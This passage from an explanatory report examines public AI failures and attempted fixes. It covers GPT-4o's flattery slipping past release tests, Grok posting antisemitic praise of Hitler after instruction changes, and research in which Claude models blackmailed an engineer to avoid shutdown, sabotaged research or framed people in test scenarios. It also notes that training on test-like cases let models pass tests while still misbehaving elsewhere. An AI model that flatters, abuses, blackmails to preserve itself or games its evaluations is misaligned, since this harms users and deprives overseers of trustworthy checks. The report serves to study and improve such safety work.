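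The episode also shows how a failure can pass a provider's checks. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both given good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on its release measured flattery. Measuring attack success would not have helped, because nobody was attacking the model.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

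Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users had provoked it, but many chatbots would have refused to respond that way.

In a statement four days later, xAI blamed a change to the software that prepares Grok's input. For 16 hours, outdated code had added instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. These instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In a thread full of extremist posts, the second instruction amounted to telling Grok to write in an extremist tone. xAI said the language model itself had not changed.

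If that account is right, the same weights produced acceptable posts one day and antisemitic abuse the next, so Grok could already write the abuse and its usual instructions had helped to suppress it. GPT-4o's failure was different because training had changed its weights. New instructions reduced the problem but did not fully solve it.

The instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model with stronger safety training might have followed "don't be afraid to offend" by being blunt about politics and still declined to praise Hitler. A tester could separate the effects of the instructions and the training by giving several models the same instructions and threads and comparing their replies. xAI said it had run experiments to identify the instructions responsible, but those experiments would not show how other companies' models would have behaved.

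xAI's remedies also worked outside the weights. It deleted the outdated instructions and removed another line, added to Grok's published system prompt a few days earlier, which encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It also said that it was taking steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it. These were sensible emergency measures, since a company can change instructions and filters within hours. But anyone who used the same weights with other instructions and no filter would still have had the same model.

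The name came up again with Grok 4, a new model that xAI released on 9 July. When some users asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, the model searched the web, found jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the instructions again. The failure resembles "ununlearning", since the name came from search results in the model's input and removing it from the weights would not have helped.

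More serious failures followed. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection, a claim typical of Holocaust denial. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a comparison of how well six chatbots recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist content. Grok came last, with 21 out of 100.

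None of these repeated the July conditions. The league measured how chatbots responded to hateful claims, not how often they produced abuse unprompted, and xAI had changed the underlying model in the meantime. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to believe that correcting the instructions had solved the problem. Running each new version of Grok under the July instructions, with the filters off, and counting the abusive replies could settle the question.

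### Does a correction carry over to new situations?

The obvious response to a public failure is to train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such training generalises. It studied a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions when given tools such as email and placed in a fictional dilemma. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him.

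The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | Size of the data | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
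| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in very similar situations barely helped. Examples that also gave good reasons for the behaviour worked much better. The researchers produced these by instructing the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, then deleting those instructions before training on its answers.

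The last row is the most surprising. In these examples the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and nothing at stake. Training on them matched the best result from the test-like cases with about 1/28 of the data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

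Low scores on the three tests were a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in that audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on test-like cases because doing so makes the test less able to detect a problem that may still exist elsewhere.

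Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on test-like cases, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which the company had changed its approach. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. It does show that a model can score almost perfectly on tests for a known failure and still fail in related ways in public use.

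Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think that safety training had taught the model to associate good behaviour with the Claude character, and that outside that character it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. A business that gives its chatbot a new name and personality might therefore weaken some of the provider's safety training, even without fine-tuning the model.

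The researchers tried to change that fallback directly. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well, none of which targeted the test scenarios. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much weaker test than training on a customer's data would be.

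The training used examples of good behaviour and no forget set, so it was not unlearning in the strict sense. The experiments also didn't measure toxic language or try to bring the blackmail back by fine-tuning. They still suggest a likely weakness in any forget set that developers assemble from known failures. Training on the insults in a test could teach a chatbot to pass that test without making its replies any less contemptuous in conversations the test doesn't cover.

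Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, reached a similar view in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team bases this judgement on experience with its own models rather than on a single experiment. It now plans to put more effort into finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misconduct that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning.

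Evidence also suggests that corrections can carry over to new tests and larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents tested methods and data, keeping those that improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving general ability. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

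The agents' success is consistent with the results on blackmail, where training on advice also carried over well. The outcome depends largely on whether the training teaches something broader than how to pass one test. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, which gave the agents a clear target. OpenAI's release tests did not measure flattery when it updated GPT-4o, and the company learned about the problem from its users.
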